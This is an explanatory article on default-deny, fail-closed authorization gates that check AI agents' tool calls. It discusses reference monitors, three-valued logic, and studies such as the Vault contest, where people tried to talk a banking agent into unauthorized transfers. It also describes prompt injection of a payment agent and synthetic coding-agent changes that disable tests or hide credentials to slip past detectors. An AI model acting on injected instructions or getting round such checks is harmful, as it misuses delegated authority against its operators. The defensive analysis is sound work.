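# Default-deny authorization gates for AI agent actions

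## What an action gate is

An authorization gate is a check that runs after an AI agent proposes an action and before the agent carries it out. If an agent proposes to pay an invoice, delete a file or send an email, the gate decides whether the action may go ahead. Computer systems have had such checks for more than fifty years, but the requests now come from a language model. The model composes them from whatever text it has read, including text written by strangers, and can issue many of them while nobody is watching.

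The strict form of the gate uses default deny, which means it refuses any action that no rule explicitly permits. It also fails closed, so the action does not run if the gate breaks or loses a source of information it depends on. If a check can return neither a pass nor a fail, for instance because a database is unreachable, the gate suspends the action and hands the decision to a person with authority over it, which engineers call escalation.

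### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs software around it, often called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In one of Bolin's examples, the function is a command shell and the argument is a command to print a project's README file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

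An action gate sits between the model emitting a tool call and the harness executing it. The call is a few lines of text in a fixed format, and it has no effect outside the model until the harness executes it.

For example, an agent that handles a company's bills proposes to pay a supplier's €200 invoice. Company policy allows it to make payments of up to €500 to suppliers on an approved list. The agent has already spent €700 of its €1,000 daily budget. The payment also depends on the assumptions that the invoice is still unpaid and that the finance team has not placed a fraud hold on the supplier, which it does to stop payments to suppliers it suspects.

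If the supplier is on the list, the payment looks fine, because €200 is below the €500 limit and would bring the day's spending to €900, with €100 to spare. To check this, the gate has to get the limit and the list from a policy file, the €700 from a spending record, the invoice's status from the accounts system, and any hold from wherever the finance team records it. Any of these sources can be stale or unreachable. The agent's own statement that the invoice is unpaid is poor evidence, since the agent may have read that an hour ago or in an email from the supplier.

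*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formally describes the interruption as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The monitor suspends the proposed tool call *t* and computes the state that would follow from the current state *s*, written *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). A policy function Π then maps *s′* to Allow or Block. For the invoice, *s* has €700 spent and an open bill, while *s′* has €900 spent and the bill closed. If the result is Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state. If it is Block, the monitor keeps *s* and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. The monitor calculates *s′* from its own record, so any error in that record carries over into the verdict.

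After the gate refuses an action, the agent can continue its turn and propose another, such as a smaller payment or the same payment through a different tool. The gate has to judge that proposal as well.

### Deciding and enforcing

A gate does two jobs, often in separate components. The decision point evaluates the proposed action and returns a verdict. The enforcement point sits in the execution path and runs or blocks the action according to that verdict.

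*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a design that separates deciding whether an action is allowed from enforcing that decision. A monitor puts the type of action, the tool's arguments and the surrounding context into a descriptor, then queries a separate policy engine, which evaluates rules in Datalog, a logic-based query language. If the engine returns "deny", the monitor blocks the action by not releasing it to the tool.

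Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a simpler version. A user can register a hook, typically a small script that Claude Code runs before a tool call. In an example from the documentation, the model is about to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. The script reads the command, finds `rm -rf` and prints a decision to deny. Claude Code reads the decision, blocks the call and shows the model the reason. So the script is the decision point and Claude Code is the enforcement point. If the script prints nothing, that doesn't approve the call, and Claude Code applies its ordinary permission rules.

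A verdict is only advice unless it is enforced. However good the rules are, a policy service cannot stop a payment if the payment agent's own code queries the service and then pays whatever the reply, or if the agent holds bank credentials that work without the service. In *Faramesh*, a paper from the company developing the system of that name, Fatmi (2026) uses cryptography to link decision and enforcement: the decision point signs a permission for one particular action, and the enforcement point rejects any action that arrives without a valid permission. This protects only the tools that check for the signature. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, the enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible and which effects a system can block.

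### The older principles

Most of the ideas behind action gates predate language models by half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers, and two of them underlie every gate described here.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" calls this principle fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Access is denied by default, and the designer has to justify each exception. The paper credits the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and argues for it on the grounds that mistakes in a permission-based design tend to be noticed in normal use. For example, if someone forgets to add a legitimate supplier to an approved list, the payment fails and the supplier complains within the week. If someone forgets to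 add a fraudulent supplier to a forbidden list, the payment goes through and possibly nobody notices.

The other principle is complete mediation, which requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to include start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to switch checks off. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing earlier decisions, because those decisions become wrong when someone's authority changes.

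"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" describes a wall around each protected object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. An agent gate is the guard, and it offers little protection if the agent can reach the object another way.

The same concern runs through the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described in a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. A reference monitor checks each attempt by any program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Later writers usually give it four properties:

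- Non-bypassable: no route to the protected object goes around the monitor.
- Evaluable: the monitor is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test it completely.
- Always invoked: the monitor runs on every request, with no exempt mode or privileged class of program.
- Tamper-proof: the programs under its control cannot alter it.

Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to test, and added, when discussing certification, that nobody must be able to circumvent it. The report gives the Honeywell 635 computer as an example of failure. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a device, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. Counting GCOS III as part of the checking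 mechanism would bring the mechanism to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

Agent frameworks face the same dilemma. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for gates that run as a hook inside an agent framework, and claims that no tool call can run without the gate's permission. The claim rests on a stated assumption that the framework correctly invokes the hook and that no attacker has compromised it. "Always invoked" is therefore a premise of the design, and the framework is part of what one has to trust. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, a company in this market.

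Evaluability is harder to achieve than one might expect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) follows the reference monitor closely in one respect. It intercepts system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system, and evaluates them before they execute, so a denied operation never takes effect. But one of its deciding components is a language model that judges whether a request is necessary and safe, and a cache reuses those judgments when the request recurs in the same run. It is hard to see how anyone could test a language model completely in Anderson's sense, and the cache is the kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Uchibeke keeps language models out of the evaluation, so the same inputs always give the same verdict, but fixed rules can judge only the cases that their writers anticipated.

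### Default deny and fail closed

People often treat "default deny" and "fail closed" as synonyms, and the old name "fail-safe defaults" probably adds to the confusion because it borrows from both. Default deny means the gate blocks any action that no rule covers, while fail closed means it blocks actions when the check itself breaks.

Suppose the payment agent proposes to pay a supplier who is not on the approved list. The gate is working normally and has no rule that permits the payment, so under default deny it blocks the payment. Now suppose the supplier is on the list, but the server that holds the list has crashed. A rule permitting the payment exists, but the gate cannot read it. Whether the payment goes through depends on whether the gate fails open or fails closed, which default deny does not determine.

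A gate that denies by default can still fail open, meaning that it allows calls when the authorization service is down. The Open Agent Passport gives each agent a signed credential that lists its capabilities, and the gate refuses any call outside the list. The gate normally also refuses calls when the service is down, but Uchibeke's design lets operators switch to failing open during development or migration, with a note in the audit log. An attacker could then get unlisted calls through by taking down the service.

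The same thing can happen by accident. In documentation from July 2025, Anthropic specified that a Claude Code hook blocks a tool call if the script ends with exit code 2, and that any other error code lets execution continue. Programs that crash commonly end with code 1. A user could write a careful allow-list, and an unexpected input that crashed the script would still let the call through. Anthropic later documented similar behaviour for hooks that call a tool on a separate server. If the server is not connected, the hook reports an error and execution continues. Recent versions let users set some kinds of hook to block on failure, but this is not the default.

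A gate can also work by exclusion and fail closed. The `rm -rf` script blocks commands that match one pattern and allows everything else. If it is configured to block whenever it fails, it fails closed, but while working it still allows `find /tmp/build -delete`, which empties the same directory. A payment gate with a blacklist of known fraudsters has the same weakness. It may freeze every payment when the blacklist is unreachable, but the rest of the time it allows payments to any fraudster whom nobody has reported yet.

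A gate can deny by default at one level and allow by default at another. The Open Agent Passport denies any capability that is missing from the credential. Within a permitted capability, it allows any action that no rule rejects, unless the credential requires human approval. Its sample refund policy rejects an amount over the limit, an unsupported currency or an unlisted reason. A refund to the wrong customer would pass these rules if its amount, currency and reason were acceptable. When a vendor describes a product as "default deny", it is therefore worth finding out which level the phrase refers to.

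### Training, sandboxes and logs

Training, sandboxes and logging are safeguards related to gates. Training makes the model less likely to propose a bad payment, but it cannot guarantee any single output or stop a proposal once the model has made it. A sandbox confines running code to certain files and network addresses. If the bank's address is among them, the sandbox treats a payment of €20,000 much the same as one of €200. Uchibeke points out that sandboxes do not enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients. A sandbox also may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, the one in Codex applies to its built-in shell, while tools from outside servers have to supply their own protection. Gates still need sandboxes, because a gate that approves the running of a script may not detect anything the script then does. Logging records actions after they happen. Saltzer and Schroeder called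 it compromise recording and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet: a thief can get in, but the damage will show. That is useful for a battle plan, which the owner can replace after learning that someone has read it. A log entry for a fraudulent €200 payment shows the company where the money went but does not recover it.

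## The rule that every check must pass

The €200 invoice has to meet five conditions, from the approved list to the fraud hold. The gate can check each condition separately, but it has to return a single verdict. The strictest way to combine the results is to require every check to pass.

In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues at Volkswagen Digital Services and the truck maker Scania propose this rule for agents inside companies. Their design allows a tool call only if the caller's role, the agent's own permissions, the class of data, the budget and any required approval all permit it. In one of their examples, an agent audits invoices. A user's right to open the audit application does not determine which classes of invoice the user may inspect, or whether a high-value exception needs a person's approval.

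The rule is trivial when every check returns yes or no. It needs more thought once a check can return neither.

### Pass, fail and unknown

A check takes a proposed action and returns pass, fail or unknown. The fraud-hold check passes if the gate has read the current list of holds and the supplier is not on it. It fails if the supplier is on it. If the gate could not read the list, or has only a copy older than the company accepts, the result is unknown.

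Programmers have to write the third result, "unknown", explicitly. A function that searches a list and returns "no hold found" may return the same thing when the list has failed to load, and the check then passes without any information. Unknown means that the gate has no information about the hold, whether the supplier is a known fraudster or has been reliable for twenty years, so it is different from medium risk.

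The usual rule for combining such results comes from the logician Stephen Kleene, who published it in 1938 and again in 1952. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Many-Valued Logic* explains, Kleene was reasoning about computations that produce no output for some inputs, and used the third value for those cases. That is close to the situation of a gate waiting for a server that never replies. For two checks joined by "and", Kleene's strong logic gives:

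| | Fail | Unknown | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fail** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Unknown** | Fail | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Pass** | Fail | Unknown | Pass |

If fail is 0, unknown is ½ and pass is 1, the combined result of any number of checks is the minimum of their values. A fail and an unknown make a fail because one check has failed however the unknown one turns out. A pass and an unknown make an unknown because the result depends on the unknown check.

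Logicians also have a "weak" table, in which the third value stands for nonsense and any combination that includes it takes that value, so a fail and an unknown make an unknown. A gate that used this table would refer payments to people even when a failed check was already enough to refuse them.

The gate still has to turn the combined result into a verdict. One mapping is:

- If any check fails, deny.
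- If no check fails but at least one is unknown, escalate.
- If all checks pass, allow.

Kleene's table leaves this mapping to the designer, who could deny on unknown or fail open and allow. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the standards body OASIS, is the successor to *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), an established language for writing access policies. In the draft, a decision point returns Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable, where Indeterminate roughly corresponds to unknown. The draft explicitly leaves the behaviour on Indeterminate undefined for one kind of enforcement point. A note elsewhere in the draft requires an enforcement point to deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the behaviour undefined.

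Here is the invoice under three sets of circumstances:

| Check | All sources working | Hold list unreachable | Hold list unreachable, €900 already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier on approved list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Amount at most €500 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Day's spending at most €1,000 | Pass (€900) | Pass (€900) | Fail (€1,100) |
| Invoice unpaid | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No fraud hold | Pass | Unknown | Unknown |
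| **Verdict** | **Allow** | **Escalate** | **Deny** |

In the second case, someone in finance can find out whether there is a hold, then release or refuse the payment. In the third case, asking about the hold would be pointless because the payment exceeds the budget either way. If the company decides to raise the budget, that changes the policy, and the gate would have to evaluate the payment again.

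The order of the checks does not affect the result, because the minimum of a set of numbers does not depend on their order. The order does affect speed, because the gate can stop as soon as one check fails. It cannot stop at the first unknown, because a later check might fail. If the gate escalated as soon as the hold list timed out, it would send the third payment to a person unnecessarily.

Adding a check can make the verdict stricter but never more lenient. This is the rule's attraction and also its main drawback. Suppose each check comes back unknown once in 100 times, independently of the others. With five checks, about 5% of proposals would have at least one unknown, and with twenty checks, about 18% would. In practice, sources often go down together, so whoever has to answer the unknowns would probably get them in bursts.

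### The Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, builds a larger scheme around the same rule and calls it a Runtime Assurance Contract. The sole author has posts at a business college and a military research institute in Ukraine, and at a company called healthPrecision in New York. The contract is a specification of what a policy has to contain before an agent may take actions with serious consequences. It has six parts:

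- a boundary that sorts actions into allowed, forbidden and needing review;
- a rule for which software components may perform which tasks;
- a policy that selects the next step;
- the people who may approve actions, and their capacity to respond in time;
- a format for recording evidence about every step;
- a set of mandatory checks, each of which returns 1 for pass, 0 for fail or ⊥ for unknown.

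The permission formula is:

Permit = [δ = act] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

Here δ is the step the policy has selected, and g₁ to gₙ are the results of the checks that apply. A square bracket is true if the statement inside it is true, and false otherwise. So [g = 1] is false if a check fails or its result is unknown, and either is enough to block the action.

The first bracket is there because the policy and the checks can go wrong separately. The action does not run if all the checks pass but the policy has selected "verify", or if the policy selects "act" by mistake while a check is failing.

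The formula determines only whether the action may run. If the action is refused, the policy determines whether to retry, switch to another component, escalate, defer or stop. In one of Zabolotnii's examples, an agent is preparing a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The check on the list fails, and the policy selects a retry, so the agent fetches a fresh list. The order then needs a qualified clinician, so the next step is to escalate.

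This differs a little from the simple mapping to allow, escalate and deny, and it suits some failures better. For example, a payment gate that could not read the hold list might try again a second later before disturbing anyone. The contract limits the number of retries, and after the last one the gate can only escalate, defer or stop.

The contract also bars any learned component, such as a language model, from authorizing a consequential action. A model's output may serve as evidence, but it cannot waive a mandatory check, however high its confidence. A designer could go slightly further and make the output an additional check. AgentBouncer's language-model judge could then block a payment, but it could not approve one that had failed the budget check. If the model were the only check for some hazard, though, it would in effect be authorizing actions with respect to that hazard, which the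 contract is meant to prevent.

### Checks that do not apply

Some checks apply only to some actions. Suppose the company also requires a recent exchange rate for every payment in a foreign currency. This check does not apply to an invoice in euros, so the gate should leave it out. But if the invoice's currency field is missing, the gate cannot determine whether the check applies, and the result should be "unknown".

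Software that uses the same empty value for "unknown" and "not applicable" will get one of them wrong. If it treats empty as unknown, every euro payment goes to a person for review. If it treats empty as not applicable, a dollar payment with no recorded currency skips the exchange-rate check.

Leaving out a check has the same effect on the verdict as passing it, so anyone who can mark a check as not applicable can switch it off. An omission caused by a bug also looks the same as a deliberate one. Zabolotnii requires the policy to store the scope of the omission and the reason for it, and counts an omitted check as satisfied only if that record exists. For the exchange-rate check, the record might state that the check covers payments in currencies other than the euro and that this invoice is in euros, both of which an auditor can test.

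The ACAL draft treats NotApplicable and Indeterminate differently in its rules for combining policies. Under deny-overrides, a single Deny makes the combined result Deny. The method skips any policy that returns NotApplicable, but if a policy that might have denied returns Indeterminate, a Permit from another policy cannot override it. If the decision point cannot determine whether a denying policy applies, the result is also Indeterminate.

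Deny-overrides is still weaker than requiring every check to pass, because one Permit is enough if no rule returns Deny. Suppose a company writes one rule that permits payments to approved suppliers and another that permits payments up to €500. A €20,000 payment to an approved supplier satisfies the first rule and the second does not apply, so the payment goes through. To make both conditions mandatory, the company has to join them with "and" inside one rule, or write rules that deny when a condition fails.

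Missing data can also make a rule "not applicable". When the decision point cannot find an attribute, ACAL by default supplies an empty collection. It returns Indeterminate only if the policy's author has marked the attribute as required. For example, a rule might deny payment if the supplier's record contains a hold. If the record is missing, that rule does not apply, and a rule that permits the payment can then determine the result alone. The draft warns that negative rules can lead to policy violations when attributes are suppressed.

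OASIS also warns about systems, including many web servers, that treat NotApplicable as Permit. A web address can refer to the same file in several ways, for instance by using `/../` to step up a folder or by writing characters as numeric codes. A blocking rule that recognises only one spelling does not apply to the others, so requests that use them get through. Similarly, a supplier blacklist that contains only "Müller GmbH" can miss "Mueller GmbH".

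If no checks apply to an action, it is trivially true that every applicable check has passed. A gate that follows the rule literally would therefore allow a tool call that nobody wrote a check for. Default deny prevents this only if the gate must always check that some rule permits the action.

### Adding up risk instead

Another way to combine several warnings is to add them up. Each detector reports a level of risk, the system multiplies each level by a weight, and it allows the action if the total is below a threshold:

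Permit = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ < τ

The m's are the risk signals, the w's are the weights and τ is the threshold. Researchers who study how people choose call such a rule compensatory, because a good value on one attribute can make up for a bad value on another. For example, someone choosing a flat may accept a long commute for a low rent. Such a trade is reasonable when the attributes express preferences, but much less reasonable for the invoice, because a healthy budget doesn't make up for a fraud hold.

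Zabolotnii found a rule of this type in introductory documentation from the vendor TypeSafe. The example quarantines a message if the weighted total of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be requesting someone's credentials, but has nothing else wrong with it, scores only 0.38, which is too low for either quarantine or review. TypeSafe's guide to guardrails sets a separate threshold for each hazard, so the company knows about the problem.

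A weighted score can catch a risky action that passes every individual check. Suppose three detectors each report a 70% probability of trouble, and each has a limit of 80%. A rule that requires each to be under its limit allows the action, though the three reports together may be good evidence of trouble. With weights that sum to 1, the weighted total is 0.7, so a threshold of 0.6 would block the action.

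A gate can have this benefit without accepting the trade-offs. Zabolotnii uses scores to monitor and route cases, but a failed mandatory check still blocks the action. The total could also be a mandatory check itself. It could then block an action that passed the other checks, but a low total could not override a failed one.

### When the two rules agree

Zabolotnii proves exactly when a weighted score gives the same verdicts as the conjunction, the rule that every check must pass. The result covers the simplest kind of detector, which either raises an alarm (1) or does not (0). Both rules use the same detectors, and the conjunction refuses whenever at least one raises an alarm. The result requires that all weights and the threshold be positive and that, for each detector, the set of cases include at least one in which only that detector raises an alarm.

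Under these conditions, the two rules agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. The proof takes three steps:

1. If there is no alarm, the total is 0, which is below any positive threshold. Both rules allow the action.
2. Suppose the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. Any alarm then brings the total up to the threshold or past it, so the score rule refuses. The conjunction refuses too, and the rules agree.
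3. Suppose the threshold is greater than some detector's weight. Take the case in which only that detector raises an alarm. The total equals its weight, which is below the threshold, so the score rule allows the action while the conjunction refuses it.

The vendor's example has weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. With all-or-nothing alarms and the threshold of 0.6, there are eight possible situations:

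| Alarms | Total | Score rule | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Allow | Allow |
| Third only | 0.25 | Allow | Refuse |
| Second only | 0.30 | Allow | Refuse |
| First only | 0.45 | Allow | Refuse |
| Second and third | 0.55 | Allow | Refuse |
| First and third | 0.70 | Refuse | Refuse |
| First and second | 0.75 | Refuse | Refuse |
| All three | 1.00 | Refuse | Refuse |

No single alarm is enough to stop an action, and in one case two alarms are not enough either. The threshold would have to drop to 0.25 for the columns to match. At 0.26, an action that set off only the third detector would still get through.

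The result depends on the condition about lone alarms. If the third detector raised alarms only alongside another detector, a threshold of 0.30 would also work, even though it is greater than the smallest weight.

So a score can reproduce the conjunction only if the threshold is low enough that an alarm from any single detector blocks the action. An engineer could reasonably set it that low, but this can stop working when somebody changes the weights. If the threshold is 0.05 and a colleague adds a fourth detector with a weight of 0.04, an alarm from the new detector alone has no effect, and the system doesn't warn anyone.

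The proposition does not cover signals between 0 and 1, which most real classifiers produce. With a threshold of 0.25, a signal of 0.5 from the third detector adds only 0.125 and passes. Whether the conjunction would refuse depends on the limit the designer set for that detector.

### The 174 constructed cases

Zabolotnii then tested the rules on file changes proposed by a coding agent. The 174 test cases consist of 87 faulty changes and 87 harmless ones of the same types. Some of the faulty changes use `../` or a symbolic link to write outside the permitted folder. Others hide a password in encoded text, or rename or disable the tests that would reveal a bug. A gate should block 63 of the faulty changes outright and send the other 24 to a person. Zabolotnii set the correct answer for each case when constructing it.

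Each case went through the conjunction, the score rule and a simpler permission check. The permission check compared the stated file path with lists of permitted and forbidden paths, but did not follow links or read the contents. In the table below, the first two columns of figures count faulty changes that a rule allowed, and the last counts harmless changes that a rule refused.

| Rule | Should block (63) | Should go to review (24) | Harmless but refused (87) |
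|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, first run | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Conjunction, after a fix | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, published example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, tuned in hindsight, first run | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Score, tuned in hindsight, after the fix | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permissions only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The result of 56 out of 63 reflects the settings more than scores in general. The weights and threshold came from an example about quarantining messages, and Zabolotnii applied them to file changes. All seven faults that the score rule blocked were renamed tests, each of which set off two detectors for a total of 0.70.

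Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds for the score rule, and 30 of them matched the conjunction on every case, including the false alarms. All 30 had thresholds no greater than the smallest weight, as the proposition predicts. In an early run, Zabolotnii had measured the score rule only at the vendor's settings, where it looked worse in every respect, but the wider search overturned that conclusion.

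The conjunction's zeros also need careful interpretation. On the first run, it let through seven changes that should have gone to a person, because the detector for interference with tests did not recognise the methods they used. Zabolotnii improved the detector and reran the cases that had exposed its gaps, so a perfect score was to be expected. An earlier version of the study had reported 280 cases, until a review found that most were duplicates.

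The study provides little evidence about unknown results, because its detectors either raised an alarm or did not. It does not test escalation either, because a rule could refuse the 24 review cases outright, contact no one, and do equally well. All of the cases are synthetic and involve only coding, so the counts do not estimate how often these faults occur or get past gates in real use. The gate's code is private, so outsiders can recount the published decisions but cannot rerun the test.

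In a separate test, Zabolotnii compared the full contract with another program written to the same policy, using 24 synthetic episodes with 72 attempts to merge code into a protected branch. Both programs matched the labels from two language-model judges on all 72 attempts, so the test shows no advantage for the contract over ordinary software with the same rules. A further 18 hand-written traces concern state changes between a check and the action.

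### Cases that someone else wrote

Zabolotnii had written both the gate and all 174 cases. For a harder test, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex, running gpt-5.5, write another 124. Codex received the policy and a public description of the three checks, but not the gate's code, the earlier cases or any results. It produced 79 faulty changes and 45 harmless ones.

The rule that every check must pass let through 35 of the 79 faulty changes and refused one of the harmless ones. The tuned score rule let through the same 35. The score rule let through 78 at the vendor's settings.

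Zabolotnii reviewed the 35 missed faults and set aside 19. In two, the test software had failed to create a symbolic link, and the gate refused both changes once the link existed. Eleven contained obvious placeholder passwords, which the detector ignores by design. The other six weakened the conditions inside a test, which a different check is supposed to catch. Counting the two link cases as refusals and excluding the other 17 leaves 16 missed faults out of 62, or 26%.

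Excluding the placeholders seems fair, since they are not real secrets. Excluding the six weakened tests is more debatable, because they are real faults that would go uncaught unless the other check existed and worked. Counting them, the gate missed 22 of 68, or 32%.

Of the remaining 16, seven were credentials inside connection addresses, configuration values or fragments that a program joins together later. Eight switched off tests through the settings that determine which tests run. One used unusual Unicode characters in a file path.

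Choosing between the conjunction and the tuned score made no difference to any of these, because both use the same detectors and no detector had raised an alarm. No method of combining results can make up for a missing detector. The three-valued rule doesn't help either, because a check has to exist before it can return unknown. Suppose a fraudster sends the company an invoice in an approved supplier's name with a new bank account number. If nobody has written a check for changed bank details, all five existing checks pass, and the gate allows the payment without notifying finance.

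## Checking that the action is authorized

A payment agent can have a valid login to the company's bank and a working payment tool, and still have no permission to pay a particular invoice. It is easy to confuse three questions here:

| Question | Example | What usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the agent? | It is the accounts department's payment agent | A login or a signed credential |
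| Which tools can it reach? | It can read invoices and send payments, but cannot open bank accounts | A list of capabilities, meaning kinds of action |
| Is this call, with these arguments, permitted now? | It may pay this supplier €200 today | A policy that the gate applies to every call |

Established standards deal mostly with identity. OAuth, for example, lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. Uchibeke points out that such standards establish who the agent is but not whether it may make each call. An OAuth token can be limited to a kind of action, such as sending payments, but it then normally allows a payment of €20,000 as well as one of €20.

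A gate needs to check whether an action is currently authorized, because permission can change while the request stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that an employee has delegated to an agent. The refund is allowed while the delegation is active and forbidden once the employee revokes it, even though the agent, tool and amount are the same.

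### The confused deputy

A system that checks only identity and capability can use its own authority to do something the requester has no right to do. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The programmer Norm Hardy described it in 1988, using the example of a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records.

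An AI agent is unusually easy to trick into misusing its authority, because it takes instructions in ordinary language and reads a lot of text from strangers. Suppose a fraudster emails the payment agent an instruction to send €400 to a new account, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the bank receives a properly authenticated request from an agent that is entitled to send payments. The bank would find no reason to refuse by checking the agent's identity or its list of tools.

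Uchibeke cites a 2026 flaw in Microsoft Azure's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The flaw let an attacker make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The attacker had a valid credential, and no policy check covered what the server then did with it.

A gate that checks each call's arguments limits the damage. It would refuse the €400 payment if the new account were not on the approved list, but it would not help if the fraudster persuaded the agent to do something the policy permits, such as paying a genuine supplier early.

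### The Open Agent Passport step by step

Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport is a useful example because its whole decision procedure fits in fifteen lines. The agent's signed passport lists limits as well as capabilities. The sample passport lets an agent fetch web pages, read files and charge payments of up to $5,000 each. A separate file, called a policy pack, contains the rules for one capability. When the agent proposes a call, the gate works through these steps:

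1. If the passport is not active, for instance because someone has suspended it, deny.
2. If the passport does not list the capability that the call needs, deny.
3. If there is no policy pack for that capability, deny.
4. If the passport's assurance level is below the pack's minimum, deny. The level reflects how thorough the identity check behind the passport was, from a self-declaration through a verified email address to government identification and bank statements.
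5. Test each rule in the pack. Every rule describes a reason to refuse, such as an amount above the limit. If any of them applies, deny and return that rule's code.
6. If the passport requires approval, escalate.
7. Otherwise, allow.

The gate allows the €200 invoice if the passport is active and lists payments, a payment pack exists, the assurance level is high enough, and no rule forbids the amount or the supplier.

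Steps 2 and 3 implement default deny, while step 5 allows any action that no rule rejects. Step 3 returns the code `oap.fail_closed` both when nobody has written a policy (default deny) and when the policy is unavailable (failing closed), so an operator reading the log may not know whether to write a policy or repair a server.

The rules can only compare numbers and check whether a value is on a list. They cannot contain loops or use any data outside the call and the passport, so evaluation always finishes. However, this also means the gate cannot check whether finance has placed a fraud hold on the supplier or whether someone has already paid the invoice. Version 1.0 also evaluates each call separately, so it cannot by itself stop a series of small payments that together exceed a limit.

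The procedure has no "unknown" result. If a call is missing a field, the gate denies it with an evaluation error. The gate escalates a call only when the passport requires approval, and Uchibeke states that the reference version does not implement escalation yet. Companies that want a person to approve payments have to build that step into their own application.

### The Vault test

APort, the company Uchibeke founded, tested the gate with a public contest called Vault. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The agent used a frontier language model for conversation, and the gate evaluated every transfer it proposed. By March 2026, the gate had made 4,437 authorization decisions, 2,419 of which were denials, in 1,151 sessions.

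Vault has five tiers of difficulty. Uchibeke compares the easiest with the hardest:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any recipient, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the gate | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 | 0 |
| Success rate | 74.6% | 0% |

The successes in tier 1 slightly exceed the gate's decisions because seven date from before APort had fully connected the gate.

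Uchibeke presents this as evidence that the gate succeeds where the model fails, but the table compares a loose policy with a strict one and includes no group without a gate. The gate was running in both tiers, and in tier 1 it allowed 581 of the 586 transfers it evaluated. The table does show how little the model did to prevent transfers, since in tier 1 it declined to propose one in only 202 of the 788 attempts, or about a quarter.

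The zero in tier 5 is even less surprising, since anyone could have predicted it from the policy. If a passport lists no capabilities, step 2 refuses every call, so no argument with the model could have released any money. The test is still useful because it shows that the company had connected the gate properly and that nobody found a way around it through conversation.

Uchibeke also describes tier 5 inconsistently, first as having no capabilities, then as permitting transfers to listed recipients within the limits. The denial codes don't show which description is correct. The gate refused all 1,911 tier 5 calls, but it returned the code for an unlisted capability only 1,453 times across all tiers. At least 458 of the tier 5 refusals must therefore have had another reason, which should not happen if the passport listed no capabilities and the gate followed the published order of steps.

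Participants chose their own tiers, so the groups may not be comparable. The median attempt took two turns in both groups, but tier 5 had more long attempts, perhaps because of its $5,000 prize. Such persistence would normally make the result more impressive, but it doesn't help against a policy that permits nothing. Most participants relied on persuasion, so the contest provides little evidence about attackers who would try to forge a passport or compromise the software that calls the gate.

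The comparison also doesn't measure how the gate handles legitimate payments. A gate that refused everything would score just as well in tier 5 but would be impractical for a company. A better test would use a policy that permits some transfers, then count both the unauthorized transfers the gate allows and the authorized ones it blocks. APort, which sells this kind of gate, ran the contest and analysed the results. Uchibeke promises a further paper with the full method and anonymized data.

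Over 1,000 requests, the hosted service took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide, excluding network time. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, mostly because it had to start a Python process. Both times are short compared with a tool call that takes a second or more.

### Who writes the rules

The passport's rules suit a payment agent, whose owner can decide on limits and suppliers in advance. Rules for a general assistant are harder to write in advance because the calls it needs depend on what the user asks. For example, a rule that lets the assistant send email can be necessary for one request but dangerous for another.

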